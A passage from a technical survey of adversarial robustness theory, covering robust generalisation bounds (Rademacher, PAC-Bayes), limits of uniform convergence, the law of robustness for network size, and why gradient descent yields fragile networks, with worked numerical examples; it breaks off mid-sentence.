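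Generating extra images from the same n examples does not get around the lower bound, which covers every algorithm, including one that fits a generator to those examples and then trains on a million generated ones. In the Gaussian model, such a generator would centre its output on the average of the n examples, so averaging the generated data would only return that average. Generated images can still help a real network, because adversarial training may not use all the information in its training set. They can also help if the generator learned from a larger collection.

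### A bound on robust risk

The Gaussian results depend on knowing the form of the data distribution. In statistical learning theory, the goal is to bound the generalisation gap for any distribution, using only the training set and the class of functions the learner chooses from.

One way to measure how easily such a class F can overfit is to give each of the n training inputs a random label sᵢ, +1 or −1, by coin flip, and find the function that matches these labels best. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over the coin flips:

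R(F) = average of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ).

If F contains only one function, the complexity is 0, because a fixed function matches random labels no better than chance. If the functions output +1 or −1 and F can produce every possible labelling of the inputs, the complexity is 1.

For the adversarial version, the score f(xᵢ) is replaced by its worst case under attack, the smallest value of yᵢ·f(xᵢ + δ) over all allowed perturbations δ. Call the resulting complexity R̃(F). Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use it in a robust margin bound. For two classes and a margin ρ fixed in advance, the following holds for every f in F at once, with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of training set:

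robust risk ≤ training robust margin loss + (2/ρ) · R̃(F) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

A training example adds nothing to the margin loss if its worst-case score is at least ρ, and adds 1 if an allowed attack can make the score zero or negative. Between those scores the loss falls linearly, so if ρ = 2, a worst-case score of 0.5 adds 0.75. Raising ρ shrinks the complexity term but increases the margin loss, because fewer examples reach it. The last term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. It is about 0.02 for 50,000 images and 99% confidence, so almost all of the gap between the margin loss and the bound comes from the complexity term.

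#### The linear case

For a linear classifier w·x, the worst-case score of a training example is yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is again the dual norm of the weights. When these scores go into the definition of complexity, the first part gives the ordinary Rademacher complexity, because multiplying a coin flip by a fixed label leaves a coin flip. The second part contributes −ε‖w‖\* · (1/n) Σ sᵢ. A sum of n coin flips is typically about √n in size, and only negative sums make this contribution positive, which happens half the time. So

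R̃(F) ≤ R(F) + ε · (largest ‖w‖\* in F) / (2√n).

Awasthi and colleagues also proved a lower bound. R̃(F) is never smaller than R(F), and never smaller than the added term divided by √2.

The number of inputs, d, affects the bound through the largest dual norm the weights can have. Suppose the learner limits the weights to a size of at most W in some norm. If that norm is poorly matched to the attack, weights within the limit can still have a very large dual norm. The table gives the largest dual norm for d = 3,072.

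| Attack measured in | Weights limited in | Largest dual norm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | √d · W ≈ 55W |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | W |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | W |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | W |

For ℓ∞ attacks, Yin and colleagues showed that any ℓp limit on the weights other than ℓ1 introduces a dependence on a power of the input dimension d. They therefore recommended an ℓ1 penalty, which reduced the robust generalisation gap in their experiments. The gap also grew with the input dimension. Awasthi and colleagues extended the result to other attacks, showing that the dependence on dimension disappears if the limit on the weights uses the attack's dual norm, or an ℓp norm with a smaller p.

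The extra term can be small despite the factor of 55. Consider 50,000 images, each with 3,072 colour values of about 0.5, and weights with an ℓ2 length of at most 1. Each image has a length of about 28, so the ordinary complexity is at most 28/√50,000, or about 0.124. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 adds 0.031 × 55/(2√50,000), or about 0.004, an increase of 3%. Both terms contain √d, because an image's length also grows with its number of pixels.

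The attack has a larger effect through the margins than through the added term. It lowers every training score by ε‖w‖₁, which can be as much as 1.7 in this example. To keep the margin loss small, the learner may have to accept a smaller ρ, which increases the complexity term because that term is divided by ρ. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a larger gap under attack.

### Why deep networks need a different proof

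The usual generalization proofs for deep networks go through the layers one at a time. They hold the input fixed and bound how far the output can move when one layer's weights change. The layers can't be separated this way under attack, because changing the last layer's weights changes which perturbation is worst, and the new perturbation changes the activations in every earlier layer.

One response was to bound a surrogate for robust risk that is easier to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replaced the worst-case loss with an upper bound computable by convex optimisation. Khim and Loh (2018) built a second, tree-structured network whose loss is always at least as large as the original network's worst-case loss. Ordinary complexity bounds apply to these surrogate losses. But a surrogate far above the true worst-case loss may be large even on the training data,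 in which case the resulting bound is useless. For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues avoided surrogates by bounding the adversarial complexity directly.

Another approach uses covering numbers. A cover is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them, and a class with a small cover has a low Rademacher complexity. A standard bound requires the functions to be close only on the n training inputs, while a robust bound also requires them to be close on every allowed perturbation of those inputs, which generally takes a larger cover. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports that two groups worked out such covers in 2022, but that their bounds were considerably larger than the standard ones.

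Farnia and co-authors (2018) had tried a third approach, PAC-Bayes, which measures how much random noise a network's weights can tolerate. They had to bound how far the worst perturbation moves when the weights change, so they assumed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least κ everywhere near the data. Their bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero, and κ is often close to zero for a confident network because its loss is almost flat.

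Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by bounding how much the worst-case margin changes, regardless of how far the worst perturbation moves. Suppose that an image's smallest logit margin within ε is 3, and that a change of weights alters the margin by at most 0.5 at every point within ε. The new smallest margin is at most 3.5, because the old worst point now has a margin of at most 3.5. It is at least 2.5, because every point had a margin of at least 3 before. Both bounds hold even if the worst point jumps to the other side of the allowed region.

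### A PAC-Bayes bound with numbers

The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. Add normally distributed noise to all the weights of the trained network. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average robust risk of these noisy networks by their average robust risk on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty depends on ‖w‖²/(2τ²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of all the weights and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise means a smaller penalty.
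2. Choose τ as large as possible while the noise still changes the worst-case difference between any two scores by less than γ/2 at least half the time. Small layer norms allow more noise, and so does a large γ.
3. Noise this small cannot turn a training example with a worst-case logit margin above γ into one with a margin below γ/2, or a robust fresh example's failure into a comfortable success. The bound for the noisy networks therefore carries over to the original network.

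The result for a fully connected ReLU network and an ℓ2 attack is that, with probability at least 1 − η,

robust risk ≤ share of training examples with a worst-case margin of at most γ + C · √( [(B + ε)² k² h ln(kh) Φ + ln(kn/η)] / (γ²n) ),

where C is a constant and Φ, the spectral complexity, is

Φ = (‖W₁‖₂² × … × ‖Wₖ‖₂²) · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂².

The table explains each factor and gives a plausible value for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

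| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Largest ℓ2 length of an input | 55.4 |
| ε | Perturbation radius | 0.5 |
| k | Number of layers | 8 |
| h | Largest number of neurons in a layer | 512 |
| ‖Wᵢ‖₂ | Spectral norm of layer i, its largest stretching factor | 2 |
| ‖Wᵢ‖F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂² | Sum of the layer's squared weights divided by its squared spectral norm; roughly how many directions it stretches strongly | 20 |
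| γ | Logit margin required on the training data | 10 |
| n | Number of training examples | 50,000 |

The product of the squared norms is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and the sum is 8 × 20 = 160, so Φ is about 10 million. Even with C = 1, the second term of the bound is about 42,000. With the constants from the proof, it is more than 5 million. Robust risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous.

Smaller norms would not make the bound useful. Even if every layer had a spectral norm of 1 and the network somehow kept its margin of 10, the term would still be about 165 with C = 1. Getting it below 1 would take about 1.4 billion training images. Rescaling the network doesn't help either, as with the deterministic guarantee from a feature-space margin.

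#### Does the bound at least explain the gap?

A bound that is far too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the real gap. Xiao and colleagues point out that their bound differs from the standard one of Neyshabur and colleagues only by replacing B with B + ε. In the example, this raises the bound by less than 1%, so the attack has almost no direct effect on it. They suggest that the gap is larger because adversarial training produces weights with a much larger Φ relative to the margin. They tested this by training VGG-19, a convolutional network, with and without attacks.

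| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Standard bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The bound and the gap rise together, but not in proportion. Adversarial training multiplied the gap on the digits by almost 9 and the bound by only 2.4. On CIFAR-100, it multiplied the gap by 3.3 and the bound by about 49. If spectral complexity were the main cause, CIFAR-100 should not have both the largest relative increase in the bound and the smallest in the gap.

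The theorem also extends to attacks that are not limited by a norm, with B + ε replaced by the maximum length of an altered image. For images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, that length is at most 55.4, even if the attacker can replace the whole image. The complexity term is therefore about the same for a weak attack as for an unlimited one. The training term, by contrast, depends on the attack's strength and would be close to 1 under an unlimited attack.

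Bounds below 1 do exist for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random for each prediction. Xiao and colleagues cite one such result, published by Mustafa and co-workers in 2023. Step 1 of the proof applies directly to these networks, so the proof doesn't need the step back to a single network, which loosens the bound.

### The limits of uniform convergence

Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the gap for every function in a class at once, including whichever one the learner picks. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that this approach has a deeper problem than large constants. The paper concerns standard risk, but standard risk is robust risk with ε = 0, so any general theory of robust generalisation faces the same problem.

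They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, varying the number of training images, n. As n grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43. Two well-known bounds, one of them a close relative of the PAC-Bayes bound above, grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the product of the spectral norms rose in proportion to n. These bounds got worse with more data, so they cannot explain why more data reduces the test error. The effect was strongest when the optimiser used one image at a time and weaker with larger batches.

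#### An accurate classifier with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a linear problem on which every two-sided bound of this type fails. In one version with 100 training examples, each input has an informative part (0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other) and 100,000 noise entries with a combined length of about 5.7. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which makes the weights the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (±1).

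On a new input, the informative part contributes 4 to the score of the correct class, and the noise contributes 0 on average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 1 new input in 25,000. On a training example, the noise adds another 32 because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes each score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all 100 altered examples wrong.

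The altered dataset is just as likely as the original, since reversing the noise doesn't change the noise's distribution. A uniform convergence bound has to cover nearly all datasets and all the classifiers that the algorithm might learn from them. It therefore has to allow for a classifier that is almost perfect on fresh data but wrong on an entire typical dataset, so the bound cannot be much below 1. Restricting the class to classifiers that gradient descent produces doesn't help, because each of them is wrong on every example in some typical dataset.

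The same example has a robust generalisation gap. The weights have a length of about 60, so the ℓ2 margin is 36/60 = 0.6 on a training point but only 4/60, or about 0.07, on a fresh one. At ε = 0.15, the classifier is robust on all the training data but on almost no fresh data, so a bound close to 1 is correct at this radius. Its standard accuracy is still 99.996%. A classifier that ignored the noise would have a margin of 0.2 everywhere, which is larger than ε. Memorising the noise therefore barely reduces standard accuracy but ruins robustness on new data, which resembles the pattern in robust overfitting.

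Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a trained network. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU neurons. When they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, the network misclassified all the moved points, even though its error on random test points was small. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but distorted close to the training data. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and they didn't study adversarial training.

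#### Stability

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most a small amount β. The average generalisation gap is then at most β. This bound depends on the behaviour of the algorithm rather than on a class of functions.

Adversarial training is harder to stabilise because the worst-case loss has kinks. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, the worst-case score contains −ε‖w‖₁, whose slope changes abruptly when a weight passes through zero. Suppose two training runs differ in one example, and one weight is 0.001 in the first run and −0.001 in the second. With ε = 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.1, this term alone can push each weight 0.003 towards zero and past it. The weights end up at −0.002 and 0.002, twice as far apart as before. With a smooth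 loss, both weights would receive almost the same push.

Each training step can add to the separation, so stability bounds tend to weaken as training goes on. This is consistent with the benefit of early stopping, but it doesn't quantitatively explain robust overfitting. Xiao et al. note that stability analyses of adversarial training, such as Xing et al. (2021), deal with general Lipschitz functions and don't use the structure of neural networks.

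### Is robust learning always possible with enough data?

All these bounds might be loose because robust learning is sometimes impossible, however much data there is. In standard learning, whether a class of classifiers can be learned depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, then with enough examples, any classifier in the class with the lowest training error will do nearly as well on new data as the best one in the class.

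A class with finite VC dimension may not be robustly learnable by a proper learner, which must output a classifier from the class itself. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed such a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. Adversarial training is proper because it searches among networks of a given architecture for the one with the lowest robust training loss.

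A simplified example has 300 inputs, all positive, whose allowed perturbations don't overlap. Every classifier in the class labels the inputs correctly but has weak spots near 100 of them, each a single perturbed point that it labels negative. No two classifiers share a weak spot. The data come from 200 of the inputs, and some classifier is robust on all 200. A learner that has seen 100 examples can find many classifiers that are robust on those 100, but it can't determine which of the other 200 inputs will occur. Whichever classifier it picks is likely to have weak spots near many of those that do. The full construction repeats this with larger and larger sets of inputs, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

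A learner that may output a classifier from outside the class can easily solve the problem in the illustration by taking the majority vote of three classifiers from the class. No two share a weak spot, so at least two of the three are right at every perturbed point, and the vote is robust on all 300 inputs. The majority vote is outside the class because every classifier in the class has weak spots.

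Montasser and his co-authors proved that, for any class with a finite VC dimension and any set of allowed perturbations, some improper learner of this kind achieves robust risk close to the best in the class. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) states that the number of examples needed is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

The proof that proper learning can fail relies on a specially built class, so it doesn't show that adversarial training must fail for neural networks. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the attack doesn't increase the relevant VC dimension for linear classifiers. The guarantee for improper learners is just as far from practice, since collecting a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension is infeasible even when that dimension is 100.

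## Does a robust network have to be larger?

A network can also fail to be robust because it is too small to represent a robust function. About n adjustable parameters are usually enough to match n labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that matching noisy labels with a smooth function of d inputs takes about nd parameters.

Their theorem, the law of robustness, concerns a model f with a single output and labels between −1 and 1. The inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution and have a typical length of about 1. The labels contain noise with variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. Suppose that f fits n training examples below the noise level, meaning that its mean squared error on them is at most σ² − u for some positive u. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

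L ≥ (u/σ) · √(nd/p),

where p is the number of parameters. The bound holds for every function in the class at once, so it applies whatever the training method.

If u/σ is about 1 and p = n, the bound for CIFAR-10 is √3,072, or about 55. This means that f somewhere changes fast enough to go from −1 to 1 within 4% of a typical input's length. The law doesn't imply that most inputs are fragile, though, because f need not change this fast near many inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the average squared gradient of a function that fits the data can still be exponentially small.

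### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Suppose a fixed function f has Lipschitz constant L, and each label is −1 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip. By isoperimetry, the values of f concentrate around their mean, and the probability that f is at least 1 away from its mean is at most about 2 · exp(−d/(2L²)). Because the two labels are 2 apart, at least one of them is 1 or more away from the mean, so f rarely outputs that label.

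With d = 3,072 and L = 10, this happens for at most about 4 inputs in 10 million. Roughly 25,000 of the 50,000 training images have that label, so the probability that f fits them all is below about 10^(−159,000). A class of functions must have about 10^(159,000) members to be likely to contain one that fits. A network with p 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so p must be at least about 16,500.

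In general, the logarithm of the number of functions must be of order nd/L². This logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the number of parameters must also be roughly of order nd/L², which is the law. When the labels are only partly noise, the same argument shows that a smooth function rarely correlates with the noise.

The constants matter a lot in this example. Without them, the formula nd/L² would give 1.5 million parameters for L = 10, about ninety times the minimum of 16,500 from the counting argument.

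Bubeck and Sellke show that the requirement is nearly tight, using a model with n(d + 1) parameters. The model stores every training input and its label, and places a smooth bump on each input, with the sign of its label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the bumps don't overlap, so the model fits all the labels with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d. But a new input is also far from every stored one, so the model, though robust on its training data, gives it a score of 0 and can't classify it.

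### How many parameters does CIFAR-10 need?

Applying the law to images requires choosing a value for d. The number of pixel values in an image is an upper limit, but photographs vary in far fewer directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and they call their comparison with real networks highly speculative. The table gives n × d, the network size at which the law allows a Lipschitz constant of about 1, ignoring noise and the law's constants.

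| Dataset | Examples | Dimension assumed | n × d | Parameters of networks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million | 0.2–3 million |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 15–150 | 0.9–9 million | 0.2–3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (all values) | 154 million | 11–236 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 | 1 million | 11–236 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 700–7,000 | 10–100 billion | 0.1–1 billion (2021) |
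| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 560 million | 0.1–1 billion (2021) |

The digit networks were adversarially trained and reached roughly 90% to 95% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 range runs from a ResNet-18 to the largest certified Lipschitz network compared earlier.

If the dimension is taken to be all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a ResNet-18 is more than ten times smaller than the law requires, and its size could help to explain its fragility. But Salvatore and co-authors estimated the effective dimension for images of a single class, and one of their estimates was 20. At that dimension, the network is ten times larger than the law requires, so the law doesn't explain its fragility.

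The best-known conclusion drawn from the law also depends on the choice of effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet because networks were too small by a couple of orders of magnitude. They assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. But they also cite an estimate of about 40, and with that value some networks of 2021 were already large enough. They argue against taking such estimates literally, because data on a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behave as if the dimension were d/r². With a radius of 0.1, 20 dimensions would count as 2,000, but nobody has established the right scale for photographs.

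Having more than n × d parameters doesn't make a network robust either. The 236-million-parameter network is larger than the highest CIFAR-10 figure in the table, but its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is only 47.1%.

### What the law assumes

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches that level avoids the law's size requirement, and they connect this with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting. A network that never memorises wrong labels can be smooth with far fewer parameters.

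The proof also requires label noise. Without it, the correct rule could be simple and smooth, and a small network could represent it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, this error rate gives σ² ≈ 0.13. For a perfect fit, u equals σ², so u/σ is about 0.36, and the number of parameters needed for L = 1 falls from nd to 0.13nd. For CIFAR-10, that is about 20 million parameters if d is 3,072, the number of values in each image, or 130,000 if d is an effective dimension of 20.

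Bubeck and Sellke propose a looser reading, in which σ² stands for the difficult part of the task, such as the error good ordinary models still make. The theorem doesn't cover this reading. They believe versions of the theorem without noise may hold, but proving them would require studying how networks learn as well as what they can represent.

The third assumption, isoperimetry, is doubtful for photographs. The law also holds for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, a more realistic assumption because each class or type of image can have its own component. The parameters must be limited in size, since a single parameter with unlimited digits could be used to encode any choice from an enormous list of functions. Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because it weakens the bound for the small network by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large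 one.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the proven constants are too weak for a dataset like CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other kinds of data and to models with several outputs, and restates the original theorem with explicit constants. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant contains a factor of u/512, and u is at most 1. Even for a model with only 50,000 parameters, that lower bound is at most 55/512, or about 0.11. The theorem also requires nu² to be at least 4,096 · ln(16/q), where q is the allowed probability of failure. With 3.3% wrong labels and q = 1%, this takes about 1.9 million images. The law describes how the required size grows with n and d, and the figures in the table are extrapolations from it.

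### What remains without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues proved two bounds that hold for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The first replaces √(nd/p) with √(n/p), so a model might be smooth with only about n parameters. They consider this consistent with the observation that a network with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

Without isoperimetry, the law of robustness loses its factor of √d and becomes much less informative, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Robustness*. A law of robustness depends on smooth functions being worse at fitting noise than functions in general. Without an assumption on the inputs, the standard concentration inequality shows this only for Lipschitz constants below 2 divided by the diameter of the input space. For this ball, that threshold is 1. When p is small enough to make √(n/p) large, the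 model has trouble fitting the noise however steep it is.

The second bound is of order n^(1/d) and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. As more examples are packed into the same ball, they lie closer together, and a function that fits different noisy labels on close neighbours has to be steep. Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can make a smooth fit impossible for a network of any size.

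This effect is negligible in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, and doubling it would take about 10^925 times as many images. With an effective dimension of 20, it is 1.7. The theorem's bound also includes a factor of u/8 and a divisor of at least 96, so the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant is below 0.003 in both cases. An almost flat function with values between −1 and 1 could satisfy that bound.

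### Why classifiers need a different measure

All these results concern models that must match numerical labels, which fix the scale of the output. Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not the predictions. Even a fragile two-class classifier can have a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, as explained in the discussion of Lipschitz networks. A lower bound on L therefore does not directly limit how robust a classifier can be.

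Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S, the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. This is the average input-space margin, except that distances for misclassified inputs also count as positive. For signed margins of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.2, the class stability is 1.65/5 = 0.33, but the robust risk at a radius of 0.2 is 3/5. The average can therefore be high even when many inputs are fragile.

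Von Berg and colleagues also define a score-based counterpart to class stability, called normalised co-stability. With two classes and a score g whose sign is the prediction, it is the average of |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. With more classes, the logit margin replaces |g(x)|. Rescaling the scores doesn't change normalised co-stability, and by the margin inequality it never exceeds the class stability.

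#### A generalisation bound that improves with stability

For a finite class F of classifiers on isoperimetric data, von Berg and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity, and through it the generalisation gap for standard risk. If every classifier in F has a class stability of at least S, the complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

1/√n,  (1/S) · √(ln|F| / (nd)),  and 2 · exp(−dS²/8),

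where |F| is the number of classifiers, ln|F| is at least n, and the constant that describes the strength of isoperimetry is set to 1. Since ln|F| plays the role of the number of parameters p, doubling the stability allows four times as many parameters for the same middle term.

Reversing the argument gives a law of robustness for classifiers. If a classifier's training error is well below the lowest risk that any classifier in F can achieve on fresh data, it must have fitted noise, and its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). A stability of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters. A second version covers networks with continuously varying weights and uses normalised co-stability, because class stability alone is not enough there. For example, with the score w · tanh(x), changing w from a tiny positive to a tiny negative number reverses nearly every prediction but doesn't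 move the decision boundary.

On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, extra parameters cannot make a balanced classifier stable. For normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1, any classifier that gives each answer half the time has a class stability of at most 0.8/√d, or 0.014 for d = 3,072. This limit follows from isoperimetry alone, so it holds for a network of any size. A classifier can be much more stable only if it gives nearly all fresh inputs the same answer, like the model that stores its training examples. The limit in the new law is already of order 1/√d when p = n, and it rises with p. The law is more informative for mixtures, in which the classes can lie far apart, and von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures.

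### Stability in networks of different widths

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers, with between 128 and 2,048 neurons per layer. All the networks in the results had at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated class stability using several ℓ2 attacks with radii of up to 2. Every attack failed for fewer than 10% of the images, and for those images they recorded a distance of 2.

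On CIFAR-10, class stability and normalised co-stability rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Weight norms did not follow test accuracy in this way. Class stability also rose with width in digit classifiers whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Two exceptions show that width was not the only influence on class stability. In eight-layer networks trained to classify digits, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two, and longer training tends to enlarge margins. When all the networks trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. On synthetic normally distributed data with a large variance, stability varied irregularly with width and declined in the widest networks.

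The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test the requirement of nd parameters. The law gives an upper limit on stability, and a network could stay far below it. The widest eight-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, so no network of this type reached the predicted size. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks were only about 50% accurate on test images, so about half of the distances in their class stability belong to misclassified images. Those distances add to the average, although the images count as errors in robust risk.

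Von Berg and colleagues also leave open whether enough parameters, with the right training, would make a network robust. They cite Bombari and co-authors (2023), who proved that enough parameters are sufficient for robustness in one simplified model of neural networks but not in another.

### Size and robustness on new data

The law of robustness is about fitting training data, while robust risk is about fresh data. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a simple observation. If a smooth model has memorised a noisy label, it gives nearly the same output everywhere close to that input, so its loss on the training data stays low under attack. On fresh data, no model can have an expected loss below σ². The robust generalisation gap is therefore at least

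σ² − (√(training loss) + Lε)².

Suppose σ² = 0.25, the training loss is 0.04 and ε = 0.1. With L = 1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16. With L = 3, the formula gives 0, so it no longer guarantees a gap.

More and colleagues combine this with an upper limit on the gap for Lipschitz functions. Over the whole class, their lower bound on L has the same order as Wu and colleagues' bound, n^(1/d). For functions with a small robust loss, the lower bound also depends on the perturbation radius. Neither result depends directly on the number of parameters, so neither connects network size to robust risk. The second is informative only if u exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Since u is below 1, the bound is uninformative there unless the constant is very small. The results are for squared loss, and the paper has no experiments.

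Binghui Li, Jikai Jin and colleagues proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) that a moderately large ReLU network can be robust on its training data, but that robustness on fresh data can require a network exponentially large in the input dimension d. This holds even when the classes are well separated and a linear classifier is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs.

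In one example, each data point sits near a corner of a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which lies flat in a space with one extra dimension, height. A coin flip decides each corner's class, and the corner's data point is slightly above the cube if the class is positive and slightly below if it is negative. A linear classifier can classify every point correctly from its height. But an attacker can move every point to height 0, where its class can be determined only from its corner. A robust classifier must therefore store the classes of all 2^k corners. For most assignments of classes, this takes about 33,000 parameters of 32 bits each if k = 20, and about 4 × 10^28 if k = 100. A classifier that has to be robust only on n training points needs to store only n classes.

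This qualifies the theorem of Yang and co-authors that well-separated classes always have a robust classifier, because that classifier may require a network too large to build. However, the result concerns the worst case, and photographs are unlikely to be as disordered as coin flips. Li, Jin and colleagues show that if the data lie on a curved surface of dimension k, a network of size exponential in k rather than in d is enough, and that exponential growth in k is sometimes unavoidable. They prove that a robust network of that size exists, but not that training will find it.

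## Why does ordinary training produce fragile networks?

A network can be large enough to represent a robust classifier and still end up fragile after training. In some simplified settings, theorists have proved that a robust network of a given architecture exists but that gradient descent finds a fragile one instead. They attribute this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the training data.

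### Which margin training enlarges

The theorems mostly concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output,

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

whose sign is the prediction. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss. These losses get ever closer to zero but never reach it. After the network has classified every training example correctly, training therefore continues to lower the loss by making the weights larger, without limit. Multiplying all the weights and biases by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the direction of θ, the list of all these parameters, matters.

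Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed where this direction settles. Once the training loss is low enough, θ converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the following problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Gradient flow thus favours small weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights, although a solution can satisfy the conditions for the largest margin without attaining it. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, because an example's distance to the boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖. In a network with a hidden layer, the distance depends on how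 fast the output changes with the input. Many neurons with small weights can add up to a steep function, so the boundary can still be close to the training examples.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the difference with two networks that fit the same data. The data consist of d = 10,000 inputs, where input i is 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Half are labelled positive and half negative. Both networks have one neuron per input, with an output weight of +1 or −1.

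- In the thresholded network, neuron j multiplies coordinate j by 0.02 and has a bias of −1. Its own input gives 2 − 1 = 1, and any other input leaves it at −1, well below the point where it switches on.
- In the network without thresholds, neuron j multiplies coordinate j by 0.01 and has no bias. Its own input again gives 1, but any other input leaves it at exactly 0, where the slightest increase switches it on.

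An attacker needs a perturbation of length 50 to change a prediction of the thresholded network, but one of length 2.8 is enough for the other network. The attacker can take a positive input and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs. Each negative neuron then outputs only 0.0004, but together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1.

The fragile network's squared parameters add up to about 10,000, compared with 20,000 for the thresholded network, where biases account for half the total. Multiplying the fragile network's first-layer weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten reduces its total to 200 without changing its scores. No such rescaling noticeably reduces the thresholded network's total.

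### Fragility on the training data

Vardi and colleagues then proved that this is more than a feature of one example. Suppose there are m training inputs of length √d, the inner product of any two is at most p in size, and m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Each class must also make up at least a fixed share of the data. Then one vector,

z = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0,

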